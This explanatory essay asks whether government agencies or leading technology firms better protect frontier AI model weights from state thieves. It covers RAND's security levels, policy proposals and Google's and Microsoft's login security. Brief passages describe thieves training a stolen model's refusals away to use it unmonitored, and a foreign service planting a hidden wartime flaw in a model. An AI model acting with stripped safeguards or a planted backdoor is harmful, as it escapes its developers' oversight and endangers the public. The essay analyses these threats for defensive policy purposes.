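# Do government agencies secure assets better than leading technology companies?

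## What is being compared, and why it matters for AI model weights

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies train the most capable AI models, and foreign intelligence services have good reason to steal them. Some people want the government to help prevent this because they think it guards secrets better than companies do, or can do things that companies cannot. Others answer that firms such as Google already defend themselves better than most government agencies.

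### What a thief would take

The target is a file of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, supplied most of the vocabulary of this debate and gave two reasons for concentrating on weights. The first is that they are the end product of an expensive process. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and needs only the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent for about 750 words, and the model's architecture (the layout of the network), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. The second reason is that weights are easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. Many engineers have to know the architecture, and any of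 them could memorise it. The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, and few people ever need to read them in full.

Theft of weights is hard to undo because the company cannot disable the thief's copy the way it can change a stolen password. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international panel of experts, notes that when hosting sites take down a model that its developer published on purpose, anyone who has already stored a copy still has it. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

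What a thief gains depends on the model. The most certain gain is unrestricted use. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and monitor customers for misuse, but a thief can train the refusals away and use the model unmonitored. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, an informal blog post, Dave Banerjee also sees real value in a model that a company uses internally but has not yet released, especially one that speeds up AI research, because a country that lags behind could use it for its own research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described the same scenario in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* as perhaps the one that worries him most.

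Neither writer thinks every theft would matter this much. Aschenbrenner conceded that a stolen GPT-4, without the recipe behind it, would not help China much. Banerjee adds that weights reveal little about how a company trained them and that a thief could hardly compete with the original developer in selling access. He also notes that resale is worth less when freely downloadable models are only months behind (the *International AI Safety Report* put the gap at under a year). So the case for extreme protection rests on a forecast that future models will be worth far more to a rival state than past ones were. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together government specialists and security staff from AI companies, explicitly relies on that forecast. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), lists as a primary use case a company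 close to fully automating AI research.

A rival can also imitate a model without obtaining its weights, through distillation, which means training another model to reproduce its answers. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, describes campaigns disclosed in February 2026 that used fraudulent accounts to collect such answers from frontier models. Better security for the weights does not prevent this, because distillation uses only the answers that a model gives its users.

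### RAND's scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and senior security staff at frontier AI companies. It sorted attackers by money, skill and access into five operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should stop attackers in the matching category. Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it.

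| Level | Attackers it answers to | One of its requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Logins that need a second proof of identity besides a password |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort | Weights stay on servers and never on staff members' own devices |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders (people who abuse legitimate access) | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
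| SL4 | OC4: the standard operations of leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware that caps how fast data can leave the place where the weights are |
| SL5 | OC5: the handful of operations that the most capable states put first | Outside production use, weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world |

The classes describe operations, so one intelligence service can appear in two of them. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only rarely mount OC5 operations. Thiergart and colleagues compare an OC5 operation to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. In this debate, a top state attacker is a leading intelligence service that gives its target this level of priority.

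RAND defines SL1 to SL4 as systems that can "likely thwart" the corresponding class of attacker, but it defines SL5 more weakly, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most attackers in its class. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and expected that reaching it would take help from the national security community. Its experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed about the two highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

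Anthropic's ASL-3 standard corresponded roughly to SL3 on this scale. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the list of attackers it covered at the time: criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The standard did not cover a state service that designs a new attack specifically for Anthropic, and Anthropic wrote that it expected to need a higher standard against such attackers.

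Much of the scale comes from government rules. SL3 incorporates a federal standard for sensitive information, and SL5 calls for protection equivalent to the rules for Top Secret material. At SL1 to SL4, RAND uses a series of stages published by a US agency to measure a company's progress towards zero trust, a design that doesn't trust users just because they are inside the network. This doesn't show that the government protects its own assets well, since an agency can write an excellent standard and fail to meet it on its own networks.

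### Who is on each side

"The government" includes very different organizations. Civilian agencies, such as the State Department and the Treasury, are the federal bodies outside the military and the intelligence services. They mostly run ordinary office networks connected to the internet. The military has networks like that too, but it also runs classified systems, which hold state secrets and are kept separate from public networks. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, breaks into foreign networks, and helps protect the government's most sensitive systems, so its staff know from experience how attackers work. Three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, work for the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy. Even this work involves contractors, such as Triad National Security, which manages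 Los Alamos.

The companies differ almost as much. Google, Amazon and Microsoft run data centres around the world, sell computing and security services to governments, and have faced state hackers for many years. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, and both grew from small research groups into strategic targets within a few years. In 2024 Aschenbrenner, one of the most vocal advocates of a government role, mainly criticised the young developers, whose security he thought hardly better than that of a "random startup." He guessed that Google DeepMind had the best security of any AI lab because it uses Google's infrastructure, and he recommended that other labs defend against ordinary threats by copying the protection Google gives its customers' data. But he thought Google's security fell far short of what is needed to stop a top state attacker, and he noted that DeepMind placed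 itself at level 0 of its own scale for protecting weights.

Two people can disagree about how well "the government" secures its assets and both be right, if one is thinking of the Treasury's email and the other of the NSA's classified systems.

### Who holds the weights now

Google keeps its own models in its own data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, so copies of their weights are stored in data centres run by other firms. Microsoft has long hosted OpenAI's models, and both Amazon and Google host Anthropic's. The cloud firm is responsible for securing the buildings and machines and for the staff who maintain them, while the developer decides which of its own people and programs may access the weights. A thief could steal the weights by exploiting a weakness at either company.

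RAND lists five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, a company's internal use, service to the public, and installation on another organisation's machines. It warns that an extra, less secure copy can undo otherwise thorough protection.

Government computers are already among these settings. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to install a model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers from all three weapons laboratories. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported in August that OpenAI's o3 was running there, after the machine had moved to a classified network. Running a model requires its weights, so a nuclear weapons laboratory held a copy of a frontier model's weights. Moving a copy into a classified system protects that copy but not the others, which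 in this case continued to serve the public from commercial data centres.

### Three claims

Arguments for a government role tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

The boldest claim is that the state protects assets better than companies do. Aschenbrenner comes close to making it. He grants that the government's own record is imperfect, but holds that only the government has the infrastructure, know-how and competencies to protect secrets at the level of national defence. Testing this claim requires specifying which agencies are meant and comparing how they and companies have fared against similar attackers.

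A more modest claim is that the state can add something companies lack, even if it guards its own files badly. An agency might lose its email to a foreign intelligence service and still have information about that service's methods that no company can buy. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that AI developers lack governments' access to classified threat intelligence. Staff vetting is another example. Thiergart and colleagues describe their five-tier screening scheme as the strongest feasible private approximation of government security clearances, and they leave open whether it is enough. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes a national AI security sprint in which the NSA would help audit AI companies' code, and the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would lead quarterly mock attacks on important AI systems. It argues that companies bear only a fraction of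 the harm from a theft and lose ground to competitors if they alone spend heavily on security.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *AI Security Priorities* after consulting more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. They concluded that AI companies face threats from states that no one company can handle. The claim may well be right, but the three documents represent one school of thought more than three separate confirmations. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav worked on both RAND's 2024 study and *AI Security Priorities*, and the IFP proposal refers to the RAND study as its authors' own work. Lahav also co-founded Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and governments, and *AI Security Priorities* discloses that Irregular could profit from its recommendations. RAND had outside reviewers check for that bias.

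The most important claim for policy is that state involvement raises security on balance, so its drawbacks count too. Government partners may bring more people with access, more sites and more copies. Strict measures slow research, and RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would do this. RAND also notes that its analysis assumes a foreign thief, and that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose own intelligence services have a history of using state power against domestic targets. The net effect depends on the kind of involvement. A classified warning about a hacking group creates no new copies of the weights. IFP's most ambitious idea, government-owned data centres built to SL5 for tens of billions of dollars, would change who controls the machines that hold the weights, and someone could oppose that while believing the state has a great deal to add.

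### Why breach counts mislead

The obvious test is to count break-ins on each side, and the count is unreliable in several ways.

Secrecy hides both successes and failures in the government's security record. An intelligence agency that foils a theft from a classified system has little reason to announce it, and may have strong reasons to keep a loss quiet as well. Secrecy also hides successful attacks on companies. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concluded that analyzing only detected operations would systematically underestimate advanced attacks.

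For years, though, disclosure rules made a civilian agency's security failures much more likely to reach the newspapers than a young AI company's. Federal law requires agencies to report major incidents to Congress within a week, and inspectors general and congressional auditors regularly publish accounts of agencies' weaknesses. Companies rarely publish audits of their own networks. A rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 required companies with listed shares to disclose an intrusion within four business days of judging it material to investors. The rule did not cover companies without listed shares, which then included OpenAI and Anthropic. California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now include incident reporting, though it is too early to judge their effects, according to the *International AI Safety Report*.

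Targets also differ in value. Foreign intelligence services have always wanted diplomatic cables, weapons designs and the files of people with security clearances, and they have used their best people and tools to get them. A company that nobody has seriously tried to steal from will have a clean record even if its security is poor. Few AI developers held anything worth an OC5 operation until recently, so their past records are weak evidence of how they would fare against one.

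Thefts of files can go unnoticed because copying a file leaves the original in place, and RAND observes that most advanced intruders persist for years before discovery. The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That could mean that nobody has stolen any, or that a theft went undetected. An organisation that watches its networks closely will also find and report more intrusions than a careless one, so a longer list of breaches can be a sign of better defence.

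Campaigns in which one attacker targeted agencies and companies at the same time are more informative than breach totals, because the attacker's skill is roughly the same for both. Investigators' accounts of which control failed also help, since they show whether the defender lacked a basic precaution or was breached by a method that almost nobody could have stopped.

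## The case that state involvement raises security

Advocates of a government role agree that a company working alone cannot keep out a top state attacker, but they disagree about what the state should do. Leopold Aschenbrenner wants security for the most advanced AI to become something close to a government project. The researchers behind RAND's security levels and the IFP plan want a partnership in which companies keep building the models and agencies supply what the companies lack. So does Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies how people could misuse AI.

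### Running security or helping with it

Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness argues that AI developers could protect themselves from today's industrial espionage if they tried, but that private security will fall short once China makes AI its top intelligence target. As evidence that companies can keep secrets, he cites quantitative trading firms. People in the business told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could destroy their firm's advantage, yet the firms keep their secrets. He expects China's effort to involve billions of dollars, thousands of staff and perhaps special forces raids. An unnamed security expert told him that China could probably still steal a model's weights after an all-out private effort, and that only "more or less, a government project" would cut the chance of theft below 10 percent.

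That estimate is one anonymous person's judgement, and Aschenbrenner gives no reasoning for it. He is also vague about who would be in charge, since in places he writes only of government help and cooperation, and he never names a lead agency. But the measures he lists would leave a company little to run. He wants isolated data centres guarded like the most secure military bases, researchers working in the sealed rooms the government uses for secret material, limits on their freedom to leave, and constant test attacks by the NSA. He would protect the machines that run finished models the same way, because a thief could take the weights from those too.

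Ladish (2024), who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, thinks governments employ the best attackers while companies such as Google employ the best defenders. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he argues that handing the whole problem to the government would be "a recipe for disaster", citing break-ins at the NSA and the FBI, bureaucracy, limits on pay, and the companies' better understanding of AI. He also worries about a government having exclusive control of such a powerful technology. Still, he wants more than voluntary cooperation. He is open to partial nationalisation and sees an advantage in having fewer projects, since every extra company gives attackers another way in, though he admitted that he had no clear plan.

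IFP avoids part of this dispute by asking the government to develop the tools now and decide later who must use them. Agencies or companies could adopt secure hardware and screening methods voluntarily, or a law could require their use. Private partners would help operate even the government-owned data centres it proposes, as they do at the national laboratories.

Others take intermediate positions. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, would require federal clearances and government-audited data centres only for the riskiest models, and doubts that a full Manhattan Project is necessary. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, asks for less: official designation of AI as critical infrastructure, more information sharing, and research on securing AI.

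### How well developers protect themselves

Much of the public evidence on developers' security comes from Gladstone AI, a small American company that briefs officials about AI. The State Department hired it in 2022 under a $250,000 contract, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. The resulting report, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), draws on thirteen months of conversations with more than 200 people, including cloud companies, contacts at the developers and officials from three governments. It concludes that competition was pushing developers to build faster at the expense of safety and security. The State Department did not endorse the report's views.

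Two of them later gave details to The Washington Times (2024). Jeremie Harris described staff taking their laptops to a nearby coffee shop to work. His brother Edouard recounted a conversation in which a security official at one developer dismissed the risk of Chinese theft because no Chinese model had matched the company's own. This was a poor test, since a thief would have good reason to hide the theft. The brothers would not name the companies. Google DeepMind replied that it takes security seriously, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond.

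For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed over 100 specialists, including researchers and executives at AI developers and people who had run hacking operations for governments. In November 2024 they toured a large AI data centre with former special forces operators. Their most specific allegation came from a former OpenAI researcher, who described one flaw that could give access to the company's most valuable model weights and another that would have let any employee copy weights out unnoticed. He said managers knew about both flaws and left them open for months.

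OpenAI neither confirmed this nor denied it in detail. Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, quotes a spokesperson who said it was unclear what the claims referred to and that "they appear outdated". He also quotes Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, who was not involved in the investigation. Allen noted that criminal gangs had already stolen files from the chipmaker Nvidia and that China's intelligence services are far more capable than such gangs.

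The Harrises relied on interviews, mostly with people they do not name, and did not test any developer's network. Insiders who worry about security are more likely to talk than those who are content. Gladstone also makes its living advising the government, and part of its 2024 plan called for heavy spending on teaching officials about AI. Outsiders cannot check some of its claims. Insiders told the firm that foreign states regularly stole leading models' weights, but the international expert panel had found no confirmed public case by December 2025. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, said in TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024) that the first report contained both hype and real threats, though he was judging all its warnings, not just those about theft. Arnold takes most of his account of developers' weaknesses from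 Gladstone, so his agreement adds little evidence.

Estimates on RAND's scale are even older. In February 2024, Ladish guessed that most developers were between SL2 and SL3, and Aschenbrenner's comparison with a startup dates from mid-2024. Security teams were growing fast at the time. Anthropic's had grown from two part-time members in 2022 to a few dozen people when Ladish spoke, and the company later adopted a standard close to SL3.

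Later assessments are less exact, and none measured a particular company's level, but all place developers well short of SL5. In April 2025 Harris and Harris reported that developers' security had improved "somewhat" but remained inadequate against states, and an expert who works with developers told them that SL4 would take at least another eighteen months to two years. IFP reviewed companies' public commitments and found that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had committed to no concrete measures. Actual practice may have been better than these commitments. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* describes the new data centres as not on track to withstand advanced state attackers.

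### Why companies spend too little

IFP argues that companies bear little of the harm from security failures. In its example, a foreign intelligence service plants a hidden flaw in a model for use in wartime. The flaw doesn't affect the company's profits until war comes, so its managers have little financial reason to look for it.

Aschenbrenner illustrates why no company wants to tighten security alone by supposing that strict measures would slow its research by 10 per cent. If every American company adopted them, the country would keep 90 per cent of its progress as an advantage over China. He thinks it would otherwise keep none, because China would steal everything. That comparison assumes total theft without the measures and perfect protection with them. If protection were perfect, the slowdown would be worth it whenever thieves would otherwise take more than a tenth of the country's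 progress. Leakier measures would be worth it only if thieves would otherwise take even more.

Ladish guesses that the cost is much higher, and that SL5 might take a third of a developer's budget. He thinks ordinary business incentives are enough to get companies to SL3, and some to SL4, but no further. A former OpenAI researcher gave Harris and Harris a more cynical account. He guessed that the company's leaders knew China could break in, and that they expected light punishment for bad security but the loss of all their power if they fell behind. He stressed that he had no direct knowledge of their thinking.

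The incentive argument is strong, but it supports rules or subsidies more than it supports agencies running security. Under the plan in *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, for instance, the government would speed up permits and help finance power plants for very large AI data centres, and would demand protection against state attackers in return. A requirement on all American developers would remove the disadvantage of acting alone, but it would still slow research relative to China, which is why Harris and Harris want public money for tools that make highly secure work less cumbersome.

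### What the state can supply

The NSA spies on foreign intelligence services, which no company may lawfully do. A developer that learns which group is about to attack, and how, can block the attack. In 2025 Harris and Harris found that developers received no regular briefings of this kind. Companies can buy reports on hacking groups from security firms such as CrowdStrike, but those firms mostly see attacks that have already begun. Agencies can share warnings without taking over anyone's security, and The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* cites a Department of Energy programme that already does something similar for electricity companies.

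Companies can buy part of a background investigation, but they need legal permission from the state to act on everything they learn. The state asks people seeking clearance about their debts, relationships and foreign contacts, to find out whether anyone could blackmail them. Harris and Harris think that good private checkers can be faster and better than the government. Their interviewees told them that the Top Secret process neglects much public and commercial data and can miss a criminal record from another county. However, Ladish points out that hiring laws limit how far companies can screen applicants. The Harrises propose an executive order that would recognise private checks and let developers refuse or dismiss people because of them. IFP would have two federal agencies design the screening, one that handles civilian cyber defence and one that investigates applicants for clearances.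 It cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent for the exceptions to employment law that this might need.

Secrecy law adds the threat of prison. A company can sue or dismiss an employee who talks, and federal prosecutors can already charge one who steals trade secrets, as they did with a former Google engineer. Arnold proposes classifying the riskiest models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. Someone could then be prosecuted for disclosing them, even if they had sold nothing.

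Counterintelligence is harder for companies to copy. Former intelligence officers told Harris and Harris that Chinese officials put pressure on researchers abroad through relatives in China, and an employer can do little about that. A company can monitor its own systems and hire investigators, but it can't tap a suspect's phone, arrest anyone or disrupt a foreign spy network. Arnold complains that American authorities mostly catch spies after they have got in. The Harrises want a dedicated team to target foreign intelligence services' operations before they reach the developers, though they concede that this could provoke retaliation.

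The state can also compel companies to act, and the partnership camp relies on this power more than the word "partnership" suggests. IFP's proposal would require companies to fix the critical weaknesses that government testers find. No company can force its competitors to do this, though a group of companies could sign a voluntary agreement.

Computers give off electromagnetic signals, sound and vibration, and a nearby eavesdropper can extract information from them. Metal shielding, optical cables and a gap between the servers and the outside walls all help, and any company can install them. However, the full American standards are classified, so a developer needs an agency to tell it whether its design is good enough. It needs to ask early, because Harris and Harris doubt that anyone can add this protection to a finished data centre.

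It is unclear how much the eavesdropping risk matters for weights. A common view is that these leaks carry too little data to reveal a whole model and would at most expose a key that unlocks it. Harris and Harris think some states may be able to extract weights directly under certain conditions, but they redacted their evidence. The one demonstration they describe recovered a small model's layout but not its weights.

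Companies can hire armed guards, which Ladish argues data centres need because good network security is no use if someone can walk out with the drives. But they cannot hire a force able to repel a foreign commando raid, so IFP assigns the physical defence of the largest sites to the Defense Department. A developer could still hire people with military expertise, like the former special forces operators on the 2024 tour, who identified an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 that could shut a $2 billion site for more than six months. Harris and Harris estimate that the remedy would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Sabotage could also make theft easier, because a company that loses its most secure site may move its work to a less secure one.

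Large companies can reduce the security risk from their suppliers but not eliminate it. Harris and Harris report that a single Taiwanese firm makes 70 per cent of the small chips that manage servers, and that some other data-centre parts have no supplier outside China. A developer can inspect parts and spread its orders among suppliers, while a government can ban suppliers, guarantee purchases from new factories, and map the whole supply chain, a task IFP would assign to the Commerce Department. Even so, a former intelligence official told the Harrises that the only sure defence is to control every component from the mine to installation, and the American government does not have that control for AI data centres either.

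Encryption is the easiest government security measure for companies to copy, because the government publishes much of it. In 2024 its standards institute, NIST, released encryption methods designed to resist future quantum computers, and anyone may use them. The NSA's advantage is in hardware and in methods it keeps secret. A former military security specialist told the Harrises that he wouldn't trust an AI chip to withstand attack by a state unless the NSA or the CIA had helped to design it. IFP wants the government to license or release some of its technology for making hardware tamper-resistant, which it has sometimes declined to share.

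Testing may be the state's most valuable contribution. Ladish asks how a company would know that it had reached SL5. Its hired red team is weaker than a top intelligence service and cannot break the law, so it can't plant a spy among the staff or sabotage a supplier. IFP's proposed quarterly exercises would use software flaws unknown to the manufacturers, along with physical break-ins and deception. But such flaws cost millions of dollars to find, as Ladish notes, and using one risks exposing it, so an agency would have a reason to hold back its best tools when testing companies.

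### Owning the tools and using them well

The strongest objection to this case is that none of the evidence above shows that the state uses its tools well. Some of the support for this objection comes from advocates of state involvement. Aschenbrenner lists what intelligence services have achieved to show how dangerous attackers are, and his examples include an attack on an isolated atomic weapons programme and the theft of 22 million clearance files from the US government. The same examples show that isolation and official vetting, two of the things he wants the state to provide, have failed against such attackers.

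Ladish's example of the F-35 fighter is also a problem for the incentive argument. By his account, the United States spent more than $50 billion on the aircraft's designs alone and had a strong incentive to protect them. Chinese hackers still got many of the plans by starting with the less secure contractors and working inwards, even though the government could vet people, make arrests and call on the NSA. A national AI project would also depend on many private firms, including chipmakers, cloud companies and builders.

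A former cyber operative told Harris and Harris that the government could build an AI cluster to SL5, but that he knew of no ultra-secure project of that size. Most of the energy, defence and national security specialists they consulted, including some inside the government, doubted that the government could run a frontier AI project day to day. The Harrises would limit its role to supervising the project and monitoring its security, its chain of command and the control of its models.

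The objection weakens Aschenbrenner's version more than the partnership. He wants agencies to do the guarding, so their record as guards bears directly on his proposal. The partnership relies on warnings and test attacks, which draw on agencies' skill at spying and breaking in. But a developer that lets federal testers in gives them a list of its weaknesses, which the agency then has to keep secret. The NSA has failed to keep secrets before, and Ladish's evidence that most state attacks never become public comes from its leaked files.

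## The case that leading technology firms already protect assets better

People who expect companies to guard model weights better than the state usually have Google in mind. Their case rests on what Google built after attackers broke into it.

### The Aurora break-in

In December 2009 Google discovered intruders in its corporate network. According to *9 Years After* (Ellis, 2019), Google announced on 12 January 2010 that attackers operating from China had stolen some of its intellectual property and targeted at least 20 other organisations. The campaign became known as Operation Aurora. *Operation Aurora*, a summary by the security vendor Exabeam, dates the campaign's start to mid-2009 and attributes it to a group with ties to the Chinese military.

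According to *Aurora*, a short case summary from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, the security firm McAfee thought the attackers mainly wanted the companies' source code. Google alleged that the Chinese government also used the intrusion to help it spy on human rights activists who had Gmail accounts. Source code is the closer parallel to model weights because it was a valuable secret that many employees used every day.

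Accounts differ on how much Aurora changed Google. According to BeyondCorp's *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, a website about the design Google adopted, the attack led Google to rethink how employees and their devices reach internal systems. *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams, 2019), published by Google itself, doesn't mention Aurora. It dates the change in approach to 2011 and gives convenience as much weight as security, because staff were working from home and on phones, and contractors needed only a few internal services. Aurora was probably one motive among several. Since Google also expected its staff to get more done, a serious break-in alone is less likely to persuade other companies to make the same change.

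### What Google built, and which thefts it stops

On a traditional office network, being connected gives staff most of the permission they need to use internal services, whether they are at their desks or connecting from home through an encrypted link. An attacker who takes over one employee's laptop can therefore try other systems from there. BeyondCorp, Google's version of zero trust, checks every request, even after a successful login, against what Google knows about the user and the device. This stops an intruder from spreading from a poorly protected machine to a valuable one, but it does not stop a thief who controls the laptop of someone authorized to use the valuable system. The checks are also only as reliable as Google's records of its staff and devices, and Tishbi and colleagues write that Google needed several years just to get most of the basics in place.

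A thief can also log in as an employee, usually after luring the employee to a fake login page. A temporary code sent to a phone is little help, because the victim types it into the same fake page and the thief uses it at once. A hardware login key is a small device containing a secret that never leaves it. At login, the key signs a fresh challenge tied to the website's address, so anything a fake site collects is useless on the real one. This blocks phishing and makes stolen passwords nearly useless, though it doesn't help against malicious software that waits until the owner has logged in. Google says it began supporting these keys on ordinary Google accounts in October 2014.

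After a user logs in, the service gives the browser a token, a small piece of data that the browser sends with each later request. Services commonly sign tokens with a signing key and accept any token with a valid signature, so a thief who steals the key can forge a token for any user without logging in. Google now records most of its tokens in a database when it issues them, so it can reject a forged token that has a valid signature but no entry in the database.

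This comes from the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and outside experts that investigated major hacks. The review also describes the method's limits. A database cannot protect outside services that rely on a cloud company's logins, and a thief can still copy a genuine token. To counter copying, the Board recommends tying each token to a single session or request.

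Google still uses some tokens that depend on the signature alone, but it has shortened how long they are valid and replaces signing keys automatically where it can. A spy who quietly steals a key then has only a short time to use it. The Board suggests replacing keys about once a month. Replacing a key achieves little if the thief still has access to where the company stores its keys, because the thief can take the new one too.

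Changing a company's code can be worse than reading it, since an altered program could send out whatever data it handles. *Lock Down the Labs*, in Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, lists modifying Google's source code among the things states or weaker attackers have managed. Google now checks programs before they run in its data centres, and for sensitive systems it requires a second person to have reviewed the code. This should prevent one engineer, or a hacker using one engineer's account, from putting a changed program into service alone. Google also gives each of these programs a short-lived certificate of identity, so that other programs can identify what is contacting them. In 2017 its programs sent each other roughly ten billion requests a second.

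These controls block planted code and sabotage by a single employee. They are weaker against an employee who copies documents they are allowed to read, as prosecutors accused Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of doing.

### Why "technology company" is not one level of security

In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge logins and read officials' email. After the breach, the Board asked Google, Amazon and Oracle how they protect their own login systems, and concluded that these companies had controls Microsoft lacked.

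Amazon gives each customer's users their own keys but signs only with narrower keys derived from them. Each signature authorises one specific action, so someone who intercepts a request can at most repeat it. Oracle requires each customer to have a separate pair of keys, which confines the damage from a stolen key to one customer. Microsoft had a single key that could sign for all its consumer accounts, and a flaw in its checks let the same key open the mailboxes of businesses and government departments. Microsoft had stopped replacing these keys by hand in 2021, after a large outage, and had not finished automating the job, so a key it created in 2016 still worked in 2023.

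The Board listed eight protections, each already used by at least one major cloud company, and judged that any of them would have helped to prevent, limit or detect the email theft. Security firms link the hackers to Aurora, so the whole industry had known since 2010 that such attackers would target login systems. In the Board's view, the other large cloud companies had responded to that threat and Microsoft had not done enough.

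The comparison is weakened by uneven evidence, because the Board studied Microsoft's failures after a break-in but relied on meetings with the other three companies to describe their controls, and did not test their systems. CRN's *Microsoft Slammed By U.S. Board Over Cloud Email Breach* notes that Microsoft's critics in the industry are often its competitors, who may be biased without being wrong. The Board recommended that a federal agency check every year which protections the major cloud companies actually use, and publish the results. Microsoft may also have improved. Rob Joyce, a Board member who had led cybersecurity at the NSA, reported that he had seen significant effort by Microsoft to fix its foundations (Joyce, 2024, in *Cyber Safety Review Board*).

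Even so, technology companies do not always secure assets well. The Board called the security culture inadequate at Microsoft, one of the largest and most experienced of them. An agency that moves its email to a company may get better or worse protection depending on which company it picks.

The Board found that federal security requirements for cloud services did not consistently require sound handling of signing keys or tokens. A company that only complied with federal rules could therefore have been as exposed as Microsoft was. Google's practice on this point was ahead of the government's standard, which is good evidence for the pro-company side.

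### Other advantages that companies have

Google designs much of what it runs on, including its servers, some of its chips, and the browser and phone software that many of its staff use. It can add a new check throughout its systems without waiting for a supplier, while a civilian agency buys most of its technology. But Google still depends on others for some parts, and it had to work with Arm to look for flaws in an Arm-designed graphics chip used in Android phones. Owning the technology also doesn't guarantee that a company manages it well. Microsoft controlled its whole login system but used several different pieces of software to check tokens, which the Board found made it harder to check them correctly.

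Big technology companies also get a lot of practice defending against states. The programmer Willison quotes a pseudonymous former Microsoft employee who recalled hearing from the company's security staff that foreign agents had worked there undercover for more than a decade to reach senior positions. This is one person's secondhand account, and even if it is true, it only partly supports the case for companies, because the Board criticised Microsoft. Attacks give companies a chance to learn, but the Board's report shows that some use that chance much more than others.

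Leading technology companies are also said to fix flaws faster. A company that runs a service on its own servers can repair a flaw for every customer at once, while an agency may have to update thousands of machines in many offices. Google (2013) announced that when attackers were already exploiting a flaw, it would support researchers who published the details after seven days if the software's maker had issued neither a fix nor a warning. The announcement, reposted on the NNSquad mailing list, commits Google to the same deadline for its own products. Some readers objected that early publication would expose more customers to attack. The policy puts pressure on slow companies, but it does not measure how quickly Google repairs its internal systems.

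Google also looks for flaws before attackers find them. Its Project Zero team, founded in 2014, searches widely used software, including competitors' software, for unknown flaws, and the company pays outsiders who report flaws in its products. Intelligence agencies also find flaws, but they have a reason to keep some secret for their own spying. Other parts of government don't have this conflict, and the Pentagon has paid outside hackers to test its systems since 2016. Bug hunting on this scale makes Google's products harder to attack, but it is weaker evidence that the company can stop someone from stealing a model through its employees or internal tools.

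### Does Google already outperform states?

Supporters of a government role are sometimes told that Google already does better. In January 2025, for example, a commenter on the forum LessWrong who had worked at Google for about four years from 2014 wrote that Google, as an institution, was already better at digital security than the US government. The comment was a reply to Hobbhahn (2025), *What's the short timeline plan?*, in which Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that companies needed to prepare for very capable AI within a few years and that it was probably impossible to put all of RAND's SL5 security measures in place in the next two or three years.

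The former employee first compared the two sides' security records. Hackers had stolen the NSA's tools, and Chinese intruders had got into American phone networks through access points built for the government. Google, by contrast, had released *The Interview*, a comedy about North Korea's leader, after North Korean hackers punished Sony for making it, and no news of a successful attack on Google followed. But private companies own the phone networks, so the phone intrusions count against both sides. The lack of news about Google is also weak evidence, because many state attacks never become public.

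The second argument concerned insiders. According to the former employee, Google protects its most sensitive secrets by requiring several people to act together, and it includes Chinese citizens among them. If China's government threatened the family of one of these people, the victim could not deliver the secret alone, so a government that understands this has no reason to make the threat. This reasoning suggests a way to reduce insider risk without excluding people by nationality. It fails if the state can coerce enough of the group or finds a flaw in the software that collects their approvals. The arrangement also protects only the secrets that Google guards in this way, and nothing published shows whether those include its model weights.

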